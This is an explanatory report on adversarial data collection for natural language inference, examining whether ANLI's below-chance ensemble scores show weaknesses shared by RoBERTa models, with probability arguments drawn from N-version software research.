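# Adversarial data collection against ensembles, and whether it finds weaknesses shared by a class of models

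## Background: fine-tuned transformers and tests written to fool them

In adversarial data collection, people write test or training items intended to make a trained AI model err, and other people check that the intended answers are right. The method spread through research on language understanding from about 2019, when models had begun to match human scores on standard tests but still failed on simple sentences. Writers may target one model or an ensemble, which is several trained models used together. Some researchers have taken an ensemble's failure on such a test as evidence about a whole kind of model. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the models in the ensemble are related and how the writers worked.

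### The inference task

Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference, in which a model receives a context (also called a premise) and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the context, contradiction if the context rules it out, and neutral if the context leaves it open. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave their writers simpler definitions, in which the hypothesis is "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the context.

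*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) quotes a real item with the context "okay well i live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton." The label is neutral, since the speaker might rent a flat. The label would be entailment for the hypothesis "Someone lives in Carrollton" and contradiction for "I have never lived in Carrollton."

Chance accuracy is the score of random guessing. On a test with equal numbers of the three labels, it is one third, even if the guesser always answers "entailment". Someone who ignores the items and picks the labels with probabilities p, q and r is right with probability p/3 + q/3 + r/3, which is 1/3 because p, q and r add up to one. With two balanced labels, chance accuracy is one half.

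Most inference models of the period were trained on SNLI and MNLI, two collections of crowd-written items. SNLI's contexts are short image captions, while MNLI covers several genres. Together they contain about 943,000 training items.

### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and seeds

The models in this report are transformers, neural networks in which the internal representation of each word depends on the other words in the text. They are trained in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from a large body of text without human labels. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the network to predict the hidden pieces. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. The weights saved after pretraining are called a checkpoint.

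To fine-tune a checkpoint, the researcher adds a small output layer for the task and continues training on labelled items, adjusting every weight in the network. This takes much less compute than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour of fine-tuning on one of Google's TPU machines for any of their results, whereas each pretraining run of a small BERT in *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) took about four and a half days on 16 TPU chips. So researchers download a checkpoint and fine-tune it, and most published results of the period rely on a small number of checkpoints.

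Chance enters at both stages through the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. In fine-tuning, the seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training items. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned one BERT checkpoint 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only these two things. The new layer held just 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, or 0.0006%, yet the standard deviation of scores across runs was about 0.3 percentage points on a sentiment task with 67,000 training items. It was nearly 7 points on an inference task with 2,500 items, partly because some runs never learned the task. Starting weights and item order contributed about equally to the variation.

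Fine-tuning runs diverge because training proceeds in small steps, each computed from a handful of items. A different first batch or initial output layer slightly changes the first step, so every later step starts from a different place. The runs don't converge again because many solutions fit the training data about equally well. McCoy and colleagues explain the variation among their own models the same way. Two models with the same checkpoint, data and recipe that differ only in the fine-tuning seed are retrained copies of each other.

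A checkpoint depends partly on chance. Sellam and colleagues released 25 BERT checkpoints that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the pretraining text, so that others could tell whether a finding applies to one set of weights or to the training procedure in general. Newer language models also vary between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five pretraining runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss (the model's prediction error) of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either one produces nearly the whole spread. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also reviews work in which trained language models kept recognisable traces of their random seed.

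### The models

The six models that recur in this literature are all encoders, which process a text in both directions at once and are well suited to labeling it. Generative models such as the GPT series use only the preceding text to produce the next word.

- BERT (2018) is the model of Devlin and colleagues, with 110 million parameters in its base size and 340 million in its large one.
- RoBERTa (2019) has BERT's architecture and a heavier training recipe. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, had found BERT "significantly undertrained". According to *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024), they used 160GB of text, over ten times BERT's amount, and dropped the next-sentence task.
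- XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled orders, and *XLNet* (2019) builds its architecture on an earlier design called Transformer-XL.
- ALBERT is a slimmed-down BERT whose layers share their weights. The version in *ALBERT* (2019) that resembles BERT-Large has 18 times fewer parameters.
- ELECTRA, from *ELECTRA* (2020), learns by detection. As *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) explains, a small network swaps some words for plausible substitutes, and the main network has to spot the swaps.
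- DeBERTa represents each word by two vectors, one for its content and one for its position. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model in *DeBERTa* (2020) was the first to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests.

These models date from 2018 to 2021, and large generative language models have long since surpassed them. They remain useful for this question because a university group could fine-tune one a hundred times and compare the results, which hardly anyone can do with a current frontier model.

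### Why ordinary tests stopped separating models

SuperGLUE was created only because its predecessor, GLUE, had become too easy for models. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that GLUE's designers had thought it beyond the methods of the day, but models saturated it within a year. Differences between models become small near the top of such a test. When Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the same mixture of inference data, the three scored 90.4%, 91.8% and 92.6% on SNLI.

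Changing the random seed can change a fine-tuned model's score by more than the gap between two models. By trying hundreds of seeds, Dodge and colleagues got the older BERT checkpoint to 91.4 on a paraphrase task, above the published figures for XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). The comparison favors BERT, since the other three would presumably also have improved with hundreds of tries, but it shows that rankings on that task were unreliable.

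The high scores were also partly due to patterns in the hypotheses alone. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI and MNLI with the contexts removed, so that it saw only hypotheses. It should have scored near one third, the rate expected from guessing, but it got 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI. Crowd workers who write many hypotheses develop habits, such as using a negation when they need a contradiction, and the same habits appear in the training and test items. A model can learn these habits and do well on both sets without comparing the two texts.

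### Putting a model in the loop

In adversarial data collection, the writer instead tries to fool a trained model. The writer gets a context and writes a hypothesis for a given label, then immediately sees how the model labels it. If the model is right, the writer tries again, knowing a little more about what the model can handle. If the model is wrong, other people check the item. The model whose answers decide which items enter the dataset is called the in-loop model.

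Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran adversarial data collection for an unusually long 20 rounds, using ten fixed paragraphs. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label because people disagree about the boundary between them. Each worker wrote ten hypotheses for one paragraph, saw the model's prediction after each, and earned a bonus for every item that fooled the model and passed checking. The checkers labelled the items without seeing the intended label. The team kept an item if all three checkers agreed or, failing that, if four out of five did. After each round, they fine-tuned the model further on everything collected so far and used the updated model in the next round. Workers fooled the model less often as it improved, while the rate stayed roughly level in a parallel run against a model that never changed.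 The Adversarial NLI dataset came from an earlier, much larger collection of the same general kind.

The checking is essential because the easiest way to "fool" a model is to give an item the wrong label. Of the 11,000 hypotheses that workers wrote against the updated model, 6,911 passed. With no model in the loop, 7,684 of 11,000 passed, so the adversarial setting does not explain all of the loss.

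*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a model opponent changes what people write for question answering, where the worker writes a question about a passage and marks the answer in the text. The opponent was a strong ELECTRA model. Of the questions people wrote without an opponent, 0.63% were valid and fooled the model. With the model in the loop and a bonus for beating it, the share rose to 1.86%, and the time spent per successful question fell from about 3.2 hours to 1.4. Together, seeing the model's answers and the bonus roughly tripled the share of successful questions, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

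Two related methods are easy to confuse with adversarial data collection. The first is to filter an existing dataset, as the AFLite algorithm does, by discarding the items that models find easy. Nobody writes new items in response to a model, so the filtered dataset can be no harder than the hardest items in the original. The second is to have a program search for a perturbation, a small change to an existing input that flips the model's answer. Kiela and colleagues list attacks that alter a single character and others that find one perturbation that causes errors across a range of tasks. Such a search exploits whatever the model is sensitive to, whether or not that sensitivity is reasonable, while a human writer has to produce something that another person can read and answer.

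### The worry about a single opponent

A writer who sees only one model's answers learns about that model. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions against a question-answering model. They noticed that it tended to give short answers, so they began asking for full ones. When asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but the complete answer was a mysterious island in that ocean. They attributed this habit to training with a score that gives credit for partial word overlap. If they were right, other models trained the same way would fail on the same questions, while a model trained differently might not. The 100 questions cannot settle this, because only one model answered them.

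A test written against one model may expose little beyond weaknesses peculiar to that model. Kiela and colleagues raised this problem about their own platform for adversarial collection, and proposed using an ensemble of many different architectures, with several seeds of each. They conceded that no ensemble can include models that do not exist yet. They hoped that a mixed ensemble would approximate future models well enough if its members were already good at the task, but acknowledged that they had no guarantee of this.

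An ensemble can be five copies of one pretrained checkpoint, fine-tuned with different random seeds, or five models with different architectures and pretraining text. If an item fools all five copies, this shows only that the error doesn't depend on one particular seed, because the copies share everything else. Researchers can directly test whether the collected items expose a weakness common to a whole class of models, or only weaknesses specific to the few models used in collection, by giving the items to a model that took no part in the collection and counting how many it gets wrong.

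## The Adversarial NLI study and its claim about a model class

Nie and colleagues built Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in three rounds with paid writers from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. After each round, they trained a stronger opposing model on what the writers had produced. The dataset contains 162,765 training items, 3,200 development items for comparing models during research, and 3,200 test items. Nie and colleagues base their claim that the writers found weaknesses of a whole model class on how the opposing models in rounds 2 and 3 scored on test items written against those models.

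### From a context to a test item

Each writer received a context and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the writer saw the probability the model gave to each label. The job ended when the model made an error or the writer used up the allowed tries, which were five in round 1 and ten in later rounds. Writers earned a bonus for each error that other people confirmed, and the pay went up as the rounds got harder.

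When the model erred, two other people checked the item. If both agreed with the writer's label, the item counted as a verified model error. If only one did, a third person broke the tie. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, the team used the item only for training, and if nobody agreed, they discarded it. One round 2 context defines melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer meant this as a contradiction, and the model answered entailment. Two verifiers chose contradiction and one chose neutral, so the item counted as a verified error.

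The development and test sets contain only verified model errors. The training set also includes unchecked hypotheses that the model got right. The team balanced the labels in each test set (334, 333 and 333 items in rounds 1 and 2, and 402, 402 and 396 in round 3), so chance accuracy is one third. They also used some writers' work only for testing, so a model can't do well on those items by having learned the writers' habits in training.

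### Three rounds, three opponents

The opponent in round 1 was a single BERT-Large model fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2, the team switched to RoBERTa-Large and added the round 1 training set and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as an inference task, to the training data. They searched for good training settings, then used them to train several models with different random seeds. At each turn, writers faced one of these models, picked at random. This was meant to stop them from exploiting the weaknesses of one particular model.

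Round 3 used another RoBERTa ensemble, this one also trained on the round 2 data. The round's contexts came from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles as well as Wikipedia. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) confirms that the members of each ensemble had the same architecture and were trained with different random seeds.

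| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | One BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa-Large | Several RoBERTa-Large |
| Fine-tuning data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Contexts | About 2,100, Wikipedia | About 2,700, Wikipedia | About 6,000, mixed |
| Tries allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Items in the dataset | About 19,000 | About 47,000 | About 103,000 |
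| Verified model error rate | 18% | 8% | 9% |
| Tries, mean and median | 3.4 and 2 | 6.4 and 4 | 6.4 and 4 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

To be accepted in rounds 2 and 3, an item therefore had to fool one randomly picked member of the ensemble, but no other member had to miss it. A writer who used several tries probably faced several members, which made a trick that worked on only one of them harder to notice and repeat.

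### How often the writers succeeded

The verified model error rate is the share of hypotheses that the model got wrong and the verifiers upheld. It fell from about 18% in round 1 to 8% in round 2, then rose to 8.6% in round 3. The rise came from the new genres, since the rate on Wikipedia contexts alone dropped to 6.9%. The median number of tries rose from two to four after round 1. The median is a better comparison than the mean, which nearly doubled, because the limit on tries had also doubled. The mean time per verified item was 199 seconds in round 1, 355 in round 2 and 284 in round 3. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an ANLI item at close to a dollar, compared with about 50 cents for SNLI.

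Before verification, the error rates were nearly 30% in round 1 and about 17% in rounds 2 and 3. So the verifiers upheld about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 and just under half in the later rounds. Other people did not confirm the labels of many hypotheses that RoBERTa seemed to get wrong.

These rates differ greatly from the test scores. In round 2, RoBERTa gave the writer's intended label to about five hypotheses in six, even though the writers were trying to make it fail. On the round 2 test, a model of the same kind was right on fewer than one item in five. The writers produced some 47,000 hypotheses, and the gap arises because the team drew the 1,000 test items from the small share that had fooled an opponent. The test score can therefore show how far an error made by one model recurs in others, but it doesn't measure how often RoBERTa fails at inference, or even how often it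 fails against a determined writer.

### The scores behind the claim

BERT scored 0.0% on the round 1 test because the test consists only of items it got wrong. In the later rounds, one ensemble member could correctly answer an item that had fooled another, so a score above zero was possible. The in-loop RoBERTa models scored 19.3% on the round 2 test and 20.4% on the round 3 test, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

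Sampling error is too small to explain the gap. For accuracy p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Random guessing gives p = 1/3, so the standard error is √(0.222/1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, in round 2 and √(0.222/1,200), or 1.4 points, in round 3. The two scores are 14.0 and 12.9 points below chance, more than nine standard errors each. At the observed scores, the standard error is about 1.2 points in both rounds, so the 95% ranges are roughly 17 to 22% and 18 to 23%. The items are not fully independent, since some share a context or a writer, but even if the true standard errors were twice as large, both scores would be more than four standard errors below chance.

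The models were also confident in many of these wrong answers. Williams and colleagues used one randomly selected RoBERTa-Large model to represent each ensemble and ran it on the development items, sorted into six overlapping groups. On round 2 items, the round 2 model gave the correct label a mean probability of 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the group, and its mean entropy was 0.23 to 0.28. Entropy measures uncertainty and reaches 1.58 when all three labels are equally likely. A model that gives one label 96.5% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.25. The round 3 model was less certain on its own round, with mean entropies of 0.43 to 0.54. Most of the round 2 errors don't look like near-ties that might disappear with a different seed.

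Nie and colleagues write that they trained "several models" for the ensemble, but don't give the number in the main text or the appendix. They also don't state whether the in-loop scores of 19.3 and 20.4 are for one member or averages over all of them. The README in a copy of their released code repository has neither detail. The original scores may well come from single members, since Williams and colleagues later used a single member for each ensemble.

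Whether the figures are averages matters little. The members had the same training recipe and the team picked among them at random, so the expected score of any one member equals the expected average, though a majority vote of the members could score differently. The number of members matters much more, because each member is wrong by construction on every item for which it was the opponent. Those items would make up about half of the test for each member if there were two members, and about a tenth if there were ten. Only the remaining items can show whether the members share their errors.

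### RoBERTa models that no writer faced

A held-out model avoids this problem because its own failures didn't determine what went into the test. Nie and colleagues trained several such RoBERTa models and reported their scores in the same table, although they don't use these scores to argue for the class claim. All scores below are accuracy percentages on the test sets.

| RoBERTa's fine-tuning data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
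|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| The same plus FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| The same plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (in-loop) | 22.0 |
| The same plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (in-loop) |
| The same plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MNLI is the most useful of these, because it was neither trained on adversarial items nor used to collect them. It scored 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3, which is 7.9 and 11.2 points below chance, or about five and eight standard errors. Items that had fooled one RoBERTa model tended to fool another with different fine-tuning data.

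In round 2 this model scored 6.1 points higher than the in-loop model. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.9 points, so the gap is probably real. Some of it must come from the items that the in-loop model missed during collection. In round 3 the gap was 1.7 points, about one standard error.

Three models in the table are held out for round 3, and they score between 22.0 and 22.4 on it. One of them has the same training data as the round 2 opponent. Adding the round 1 training set raised its score on the round 1 test from 54.0 to 68.7 but did not improve its score on round 3. The models used to collect rounds 2 and 3 also tend to agree. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the predictions of two models representing them across the development items. All these models share SNLI, MNLI and, presumably, the one published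 RoBERTa-Large checkpoint, so the errors more likely come from those than from the details of a particular fine-tuning run.

The development sets make the round 3 result less secure. In a separate comparison on those sets, Nie and colleagues report that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 24.8% on round 2, close to the test score of 25.4%. On round 3 it scored 31.1%, which is nine points above the test score of 22.1% and not clearly below chance. With 1,200 items in each set, that difference is about five standard errors, so luck in drawing the items probably doesn't explain it. The writers reserved for the test set don't seem to explain it either, since the same kind of model scored 31.4% on their items and 31.1% on the three tests combined. The round 3 development score could be a mistake in the table, as it is identical to that combined score. But another RoBERTa model, trained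 on a reduced sample of SNLI and MNLI, scored 27.1% on the round 3 development set, which is also above 22.1%, though still more than four standard errors below chance. The round 2 result is more secure, because the four held-out scores on its development and test sets are all between 24.2% and 26.1%.

Most of the shortfall does not seem to come from writers avoiding the wording habits that models learn from SNLI and MNLI, because it appears only when the model uses the context. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone, which left it little but such habits to go on, and it scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three rounds. The round 2 score is slightly below chance, by about 2.6 standard errors, so misleading hypotheses may account for some of the errors in that round. The other two scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The full model, which also reads the context,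 scored lower than the hypothesis-only model on rounds 2 and 3.

Adding all three rounds to its training data lifted RoBERTa above chance, to 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A hypothesis-only model trained on the same data scored 46.3% and 42.8%. The differences are 2.6 and 1.6 points, with standard errors of around two points, so reading the context had no clear benefit on these rounds. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning how ANLI's writers phrase things rather than from repairing the weaknesses. The fully trained model also scored lower on the reserved writers' items (49.7%) than on the whole test (53.7%), which fits this explanation, though Nie and colleagues call differences of this size negligible. The context helped a great deal on round 1, where the full model scored 73.8% and the hypothesis-only model 49.7%.

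The higher scores seem stable. Nie and colleagues later released a RoBERTa model trained on the same mixture of data, and it scored 73.6%, 49.3% and 45.5% on the three tests, within about a point of the original figures. There is no comparable repeat of the low scores that the claim about a model class depends on.

### The argument for a class weakness

Nie and colleagues make their inference in two sentences. An ensemble need not score zero on its own round, they write, yet the scores fell well below chance, which they take to indicate that the writers had found no mere single-model vulnerabilities but "generally applicable ones for that model class". Written out with the step they leave unstated, the argument is:

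1. In rounds 2 and 3, writers faced several RoBERTa models that differed in random seed, with one picked at random each turn.
2. If the writers had found only single-model quirks, the members would have got enough of each other's items right to keep their scores from falling well below chance.
3. The scores were 19.3% and 20.4%, and chance was 33.3%.
4. So the writers found weaknesses that apply generally to the model class.

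The procedure and the scores are documented, but Nie and colleagues give no argument for the unstated step about quirks, and it needs one. How low quirks alone could push a member's score depends on the number of members, the acceptance rule, and how often a model changes its answer when retrained with a new seed. The next section works through the first two, and later experiments with many retrained copies have measured the third directly.

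The argument also depends on the labels being correct. If a label is wrong, every model that understands the item will be marked wrong, and the shared error will look like a shared weakness. An expert who read 500 development items from each round flagged only 3 to 4% as ambiguous or debatable, which is too few to produce the scores above if that estimate is right. Later work on disagreement between annotators helps assess the estimate. Difficulty is less of a threat to the argument, because a model should be reduced to guessing on items that are merely too hard, which would give an accuracy of around one third.

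"That model class" is the vaguest part of the conclusion. Because the ensemble members were retrained copies, their scores cannot show whether the errors come from the architecture, the checkpoint or the fine-tuning data, or how far the class extends. A few paragraphs later, Nie and colleagues refer to examples "that RoBERTa generally struggles with". They infer from the higher scores of BERT and XLNet that the three models have different weaknesses, possibly because of their training data. On that reading, the class is only RoBERTa, and the held-out RoBERTa scores support this narrower claim better than the in-loop scores do, at least for models fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI.

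But showing that RoBERTa models share an error is not enough to establish a class weakness. Comparable models outside the class must also make the error less often. Kiela and colleagues, who include several of the ANLI team, later remarked that ANLI "does not show dramatically different results across models", and concluded that dependence on the in-loop model is not necessarily a big problem yet. If so, the errors might belong to a much wider class than RoBERTa, or to no class in particular. Determining whether they are specific to RoBERTa requires a comparison with BERT and XLNet, which needs care because the models had different training data.

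Nie and colleagues suggested collecting data against more varied ensembles to see how writers cope with a wider range of architectures. Kiela and colleagues began a fourth round that did this on a small scale, using two models with different architectures.

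## What it means to fool an ensemble, and why accuracy falls below chance

What counts as "fooling an ensemble" depends on how many members have to be wrong before the team keeps an item. Nie and colleagues picked a member at random for each turn, so only that member had to err. A team could instead run every member on the item and keep it if a majority err, or only if they all do. Even with the same writers and models, these rules produce different test sets, and an ensemble's score on its own test set is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and the number of members.

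Some elementary probability shows why. The estimates for ANLI below are calculations from its published figures. Nie and colleagues did not make them.

### How often a retrained copy repeats an error

Suppose the models in a class differ only in their fine-tuning seed, and let q(x) be the probability that a model from the class, trained with a random seed, errs on item x. If an error is a quirk of a single model, q(x) is small, because few seeds lead to that error. If q(x) is above one half, most models in the class share the error, but it is a class weakness only if comparable models outside the class make it less often.

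Let m be the average of q(x) over all the items that writers submit. This is the share of those items that a typical model of the class gets wrong.

Under random picking, an item enters the dataset with probability q(x), so one with q = 0.6 has three times the chance of one with q = 0.2. Selection therefore favors items in proportion to q. Now suppose that a retrained copy, which took no part in the collection, answers the accepted items. Its error rate e is the average of q over those items, with each submitted item weighted by its chance of acceptance:

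e = E[q × q] / E[q] = E[q²] / E[q]

Here E means the average over all submitted items. The variance of q is Var(q) = E[q²] − m², so the formula can also be written as

e = m + Var(q)/m.

If q is the same for every item, the variance is zero and e = m. The errors are then independent, and the copy does no worse on the accepted items than on the rejected ones. At the other extreme, every item fools either all models of the class or none. Then q is always 0 or 1, q² equals q, and e = 1. Real models fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on how much q varies from item to item.

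The error correlation, ρ = (e − m)/(1 − m), is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are fully shared. It is the ordinary correlation between two copies' errors, with an error coded as 1 and a correct answer as 0. Both copies err on an item with probability E[q²], so their covariance is E[q²] − m², or Var(q). Each copy's errors have variance m(1 − m), so the correlation is Var(q)/(m(1 − m)), which equals (e − m)/(1 − m). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) splits the joint errors of two language models in the same way, into a product of error rates and a correlation term.

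### The same problem in software

Engineers ran into this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output, in the hope that they will not all fail on the same input. If failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers in a population whose program would fail on input x. It plays the same role as q(x), with programmers in place of random seeds. They proved that even if the programmers never communicate, their programs fail independently only if θ(x) is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee called that condition probably unreasonable for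 most applications, and used the variance of θ to measure the departure from independence.

The programs' failures are linked because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. If the first coin lands tails, the second condition is more likely, and so is tails on the other coin. Similarly, an item that one model gets wrong is probably difficult for other models too.

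In the coin example the effect is tiny, but it can be very large when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the formula for e given above and work through an invented case with five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of uses, compared with 0.0034% if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time. Errors can therefore be heavily shared even when the overall error rate is low. This matters for ANLI because its writers rarely fooled RoBERTa.

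In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the student programmers. Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, q(x) can be high because the models share a weakness, or because the item is hard or has a wrong label.

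### Stricter rules find more widely shared errors

When all K members have to err, an item passes with probability q^K. A retrained copy then errs on the accepted items at the rate

e = E[q^(K+1)] / E[q^K].

With K = 1, this is the formula for random picking. Each additional member shifts the selection toward items with a high q, so e rises with K.

Under the majority rule with three members, an item passes if exactly two err or all three do, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³. Eckhardt and Lee use the general form of this expression for the probability that a voting system fails. In one of their examples, 60% of programmers would get certain inputs wrong, and adding programs to the vote makes the system worse because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on those inputs. This effect is useful for collecting adversarial items because, as the ensemble grows, the majority rule comes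 close to keeping every item with q above one half and rejecting every item with q below it.

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Suppose 90% of the candidates that writers submit have q = 0.1, so any error on them is a quirk, and the other 10% have q = 0.9. The average m is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Under random picking, each kind supplies 9 accepted items per 100 candidates. Half of the dataset is then quirks, and a retrained copy's error rate on the dataset is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 50%. The table compares the three rules for an ensemble of three models.

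| | One random member errs | At least two of three err | All three err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates accepted | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Share of accepted items with q = 0.9 | 50% | 79% | 99% |
| Error rate of a retrained copy | 50% | 74% | 89% |
| Error rate of an in-loop member | 67% | 87% | 100% |

The stricter rules produce a test that transfers much better to other copies, but writers need more candidates per accepted item: between five and six under random picking, about eight under the majority rule, and between thirteen and fourteen when all three must be wrong.

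Under stricter rules, wrong labels also make up a larger share of the items that pass. Suppose 1% of the candidates, taken from the larger group, have wrong labels that make every model count as mistaken. Before anyone checks the items, these make up about 5% of what passes under random picking and 12% when all three members must err. The items that pass the rule that is best at removing quirks therefore need the most careful checking.

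### What random picking does for the writer's opponent

Picking one member at random to answer accepts a candidate as often, on average, as using a single model from the same class. The chosen member's chance of erring is q(x), regardless of the other four. If the writers submitted the same items in both cases, the accepted items would transfer equally well. Under this rule, an ensemble is therefore no harder to fool than one model, unless it changes what people write.

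Using an ensemble probably steers writers toward shared weaknesses to some extent. Suppose a writer finds a phrasing that one model always gets wrong, although only 10% of retrained copies do. Against that model alone, the phrasing works every time, and the writer can fill the dataset with it. In an ensemble of five where only that model has the weakness, it works on one turn in five. A phrasing that fools 90% of copies still works on most turns, so a writer who is paid for successes has a reason to prefer it. Nie and colleagues presumably had this benefit in mind.

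But random picking also lets a writer resubmit a failed hypothesis, perhaps with a trivial change, and hope for a weaker member. Resubmitting the same hypothesis to a fixed model is pointless because the model gives the same answer each time. If three different members see the hypothesis, it is accepted when any of them errs, which has probability 1 − (1 − q)³. In the invented example, a retrained copy would then err on only 33% of the accepted items instead of 50%. Nie and colleagues allowed ten tries per context and do not report how often writers submitted near-duplicates.

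### Ensembles of different model classes

So far, all the members have come from one class. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written with different methods, each with its own difficulty function. Their extension also covers transfer from one kind of model to another. Let r(x) be the probability that a model of a second class errs on item x. On items that fooled a random member of the first class, its error rate is

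E[q × r] / E[q] = E[r] + Cov(q, r)/m.

The covariance is positive if the two classes tend to fail on the same items, and zero if their failures are unrelated. If it is negative, the second class does better on the items that fool the first class than on the submissions as a whole. Littlewood and colleagues consider a negative value possible in theory but see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

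In the example with q = 0.1 and q = 0.9, if the second class errs on 10% of items of either kind, the covariance is zero. The second class then errs on 10% of the accepted items, while a retrained copy of the in-loop model errs on 50%. This difference would be good evidence of a weakness peculiar to the first class. If the second class instead has the same q as the first on every item, it also errs on 50%, and the items don't distinguish between the classes.

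Under random picking, an item has to fool only one member of the ensemble. Even if the ensemble mixes architectures, the dataset can therefore become a mixture of each architecture's weaknesses instead of exposing the ones they share. Requiring an item to fool one model of each class would select for shared errors, but when the second class lacks the weakness, that rule accepts only 1.8% of candidates.

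Voting seems to help more when the versions come from different language models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs' outputs by voting. With three or five versions, voting achieved 43 to 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, it achieved less than 30%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that errors are more closely correlated among models that share a developer or a base architecture, but also among more accurate models. It measures something slightly different, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

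Gorbett and colleagues are more skeptical of mixing. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to get judgments from 15 open models on whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. Yet the share of false claims that both models judged true hardly changed, because it also depends on how often each model errs. Correlation matters more when errors determine which items enter a test. A copy's error rate on those items is e = m + ρ(1 − m), so reducing ρ by 0.1 lowers it by nearly ten percentage points when m is small.

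### Why chance is the wrong baseline

Guessing yields an expected score of one third only if the items were chosen independently of the guesses. An adversarial test keeps items because an in-loop model got them wrong. If there is only one such model, it scores zero on the test however good it is, as BERT did in ANLI's first round. If a model is instead picked at random from an ensemble for each item, each member is certain to fail only the items it was picked for, so the selection lowers its score less.

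Suppose K members are equally likely to be picked. A given member was the opponent for 1/K of the accepted items, and it is wrong on all of those. On the rest it is in the position of a retrained copy and is right with probability 1 − e. Its expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − 1/K)(1 − e).

Because 1 − e equals (1 − m)(1 − ρ), this expression equals (1 − 1/K)(1 − m)(1 − ρ). The first factor reflects the errors built in by selection, the second the models' general error rate, and the third how much they share errors. The number of labels doesn't appear in the product, so an accuracy of one third has no special status for an in-loop member.

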